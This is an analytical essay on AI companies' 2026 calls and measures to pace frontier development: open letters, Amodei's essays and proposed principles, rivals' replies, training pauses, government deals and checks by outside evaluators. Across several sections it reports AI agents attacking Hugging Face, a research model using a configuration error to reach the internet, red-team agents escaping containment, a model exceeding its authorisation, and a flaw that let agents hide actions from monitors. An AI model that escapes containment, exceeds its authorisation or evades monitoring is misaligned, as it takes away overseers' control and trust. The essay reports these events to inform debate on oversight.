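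In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of others in signing a much shorter statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The statement doesn't propose any measures, so signing it didn't require anyone to stop training larger models, and the three companies continued. It was one of several reasons governments paid more attention to AI risks that year, and 28 countries signed a declaration on those risks at Bletchley Park in England in November.

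In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The chief executives of the leading AI companies did not sign, and their companies continued development.

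In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to do it together.

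The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That made it easier for people who disagree about the danger to sign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, added that a badly designed scheme could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further than the statement and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The people with the most power to slow AI down have generally signed the requests that demanded least of them, while the strictest request came mostly from people outside their companies.

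### Amodei's two essays

In June 2026, Anthropic still thought a company could achieve little by slowing down alone, because a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). Even a joint pause by the leading companies would need rules for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it. OpenAI argued in the same week that democratic governments should make the rules, and that the pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

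Two developments then convinced Amodei that the industry had to slow down. AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

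He still thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn how to align stronger systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He would use the extra time for alignment, security, testing, and interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model), according to Business Standard. He also wants the public to have more time to debate how society should use AI.

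This is a good reason to think that a pause would help alignment research more now than in 2023. It is a weaker criticism of the 2023 letter, whose signatories also wanted laboratories to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The laboratories could have started that work without better models. Amodei asked for much the same thing three years later, when the companies had less time to set it up.

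His September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The first is the only step Anthropic promised to take regardless of what others did. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, passes and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Infobae objected that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, and that any slowdown still depended on other companies.

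The November essay partly answers this. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles that Amodei wants American law to apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or bodies they license, test and audit models. The authorities can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
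- Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The authorities can stop a company from training or deploying a model that reaches a certain capability without the safety and security to match.

The second and fifth principles would be the biggest change, because they would let officials stop a company that wanted to continue. Amodei would let individual states pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules could still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

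Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January and began testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. It moved dozens of technical staff from work such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few people can access. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and is holding back new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

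### Rivals' replies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed in September that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to let in evaluators on similar terms. Musk, who had proposed in July that competitors review each other's models before release, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own plan for a standards body, which would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe enough. Of the three, only Altman matched a specific commitment. Business Standard reported all three comments.

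Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he told the companies to police themselves and said they needed neither permission nor a cartel to do it. This is a fair reply to a company that asks for a law before taking precautions it could take alone, but it doesn't address precautions that are too expensive for a company to take when its rivals don't.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train frontier models, had attacked Amodei's position more than a year earlier, in June 2025. He said Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that the way to develop AI safely was to do it in the open. He also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia earns more when AI companies expand faster.

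OpenAI made its own proposal in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits they would not cross until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI. He would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports OpenAI log-perplexity figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. High-impact abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing evenly among 2.7 possible continuations. The equivalent number is 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.0 for a model at 0.69. Small changes in this measure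 can evidently accompany large changes in what a model can do.

Developers couldn't avoid a limit on perplexity by finding a more efficient training method, as they could with a cap on computing power. But perplexity covers only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same score, although OpenAI built them nearly three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came mostly from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, grew about fiftyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a limit on perplexity alone would have done almost nothing to restrain that growth. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, since each company divides text differently and tests on different data. These problems are presumably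 why Pachocki also wants other measurements.

He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. Infobae found no signed agreement and no public reply from other companies by 23 November.

A week later, on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their argument that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. This worry differs from misalignment and is closer to gradual disempowerment. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes OpenAI as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than give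 up humanity's control over its future. That statement commits OpenAI to very little until someone specifies what would count as giving up control.

### What the companies actually slowed

OpenAI had paused some work before either of Amodei's essays. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reproduces an August post in which Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety. The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

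| | What stopped | What continued | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security tests | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models | At least six weeks, still in force in early December |

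The first row leaves out some restrictions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI separately stopped running frontier models in research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI let this work resume case by case, and in mid-August a significant part of it was still waiting for more secure systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run restarted on 28 August. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on securing its systems.

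During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents had found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It repaired these weaknesses before it resumed training. It also said that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors, but this would not be reassuring if future agents were better at hiding their activity.

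This is the best example so far of a short delay that made something safer, because OpenAI knew what it was looking for and could test whether it had found it. Stronger containment doesn't improve a model's goals, though. Eleven days is enough to find and fix a software flaw, but nobody has suggested it is enough to solve alignment.

On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. But halting a release doesn't stop research, and the perplexity figures OpenAI published in November already included GPT-6.2 and a further internal model.

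Anthropic's delay differs from OpenAI's pauses because no particular incident caused it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Both views can be right, because a company can lose much of its lead without much changing for the rest of the world.

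Public releases showed no obvious slowdown in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's head of product management for research told CNBC.

### Governments and the public

Trump rejected a slowdown in September. According to Freedom Bunker, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Amodei shouldn't be in charge of Anthropic if he really thinks the technology might wipe out humanity. Amodei's answer is the "Race to the Top", which helps only if Anthropic makes its rivals more careful and not just faster.

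On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down. It relies on the industry to regulate itself, with several layers of oversight that include internal controls and an outside auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* explains. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the accord because it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

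China's response was mixed as well. Alberto, writing on the AI site The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The criticism has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while asking China to cooperate. By the end of September, though, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

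American states have gone further than the federal government in passing AI laws. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. In 2025, Congress considered barring state AI regulation without setting federal rules in its place. Amodei publicly opposed the proposal.

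Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its 2025 statement, 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

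These results show that people care about safety, but not how much they would give up for it. Neither question mentions China, and respondents didn't have to weigh a delay against medical treatments that might arrive later. The 64% also includes both people who want proof of safety first and people who want a permanent ban. The institute that commissioned the second poll was campaigning for a prohibition, although Gallup's result points the same way. AI researchers are much more evenly split. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about as many preferred faster development as slower.

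### Are the calls good for business?

The timing is the most obvious reason for suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. The share price rose 15.9% that day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that investors did not treat the delay as a cost, but its author admits that some funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a stock index. The same blog points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. The prospectus presented the delay as a risk to investors, but after the listing it became an example of leadership on safety.

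Others think the rules themselves would benefit Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued in Freedom Bunker that big laboratories can afford many lawyers and would write the rules to keep others out. He also called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could shut it off. Another critic thinks that Anthropic missed its schedule and that it wants the law to make its competitors wait.

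These accusations partly conflict, since an established leader would want rules that keep newcomers out, while a company that had fallen behind would want rules that hold back the leaders. Parts of Amodei's proposal also fit neither motive well. A company trying to protect itself would usually ask for a single weak federal law and immunity if it complied, and he opposes both. But a company risks little by asking for a law that binds everyone if it expects the law to fail.

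Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI accepted what it calls a "real competitive cost" in September and published figures that give competitors a clearer view of its progress. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals. None of this proves that the companies are sincere, and they could be both sincere and self-interested. Le Pogam's worry about the regulator would be just as serious if Amodei had no financial interest, so it deserves an answer on its merits.

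### Are they far too little?

In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider Anthropic's appeal a genuine call to slow down, because Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) accepts that Anthropic was right to issue a warning but argues that the company understated both the risks and how hard AI will be to control.

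Mowshowitz makes the most detailed version of this complaint. He supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would stop a company determined to evade them. The major laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless someone can act on a bad result. A company could also write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed nothing. He notes that Anthropic has one safety document for California's SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. He also says that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

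The events of 2026 support this charge better than the charge of commercial motive. The known pauses in training lasted days or weeks, and sales continued. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But in June Anthropic had argued that if it slowed down alone, it would mostly help its rivals, and by November it was delaying a training run by six weeks without any promise from them. That is a real change, though six weeks is a small part of the year or two that Amodei thinks would be useful.

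### What is binding, and what can outsiders check?

Amodei agrees that voluntary promises aren't enough. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

| Commitment | Legal force | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding on the largest developers | Published safety frameworks, but not whether they are adequate |
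| White House accord | None | Whatever the outside auditors may disclose |
| Embedded evaluators | None | Evaluators' published findings, after the company removes sensitive parts |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None | Neither the original start date nor the new one |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's common limits | None, and only proposed | OpenAI's own perplexity figures |

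Anthropic could abandon its delay at any time without breaking any rule. The prospectus is some indirect evidence that the delay happened, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. For that reason, even the critic at Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. But investor protections cover only the truth of the statement, so they give no assurance about the quality of the safety work.

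Evaluators inside the companies are the best hope of checking the rest, and they have already found problems the companies missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

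Evaluators' access is also narrower than the September promise suggested. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing something valuable by letting evaluators in, but don't treat them like employees because they want to protect trade secrets. When METR reported on the speed of Anthropic's progress in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but readers can't tell whether the redactions were necessary, so they have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see.
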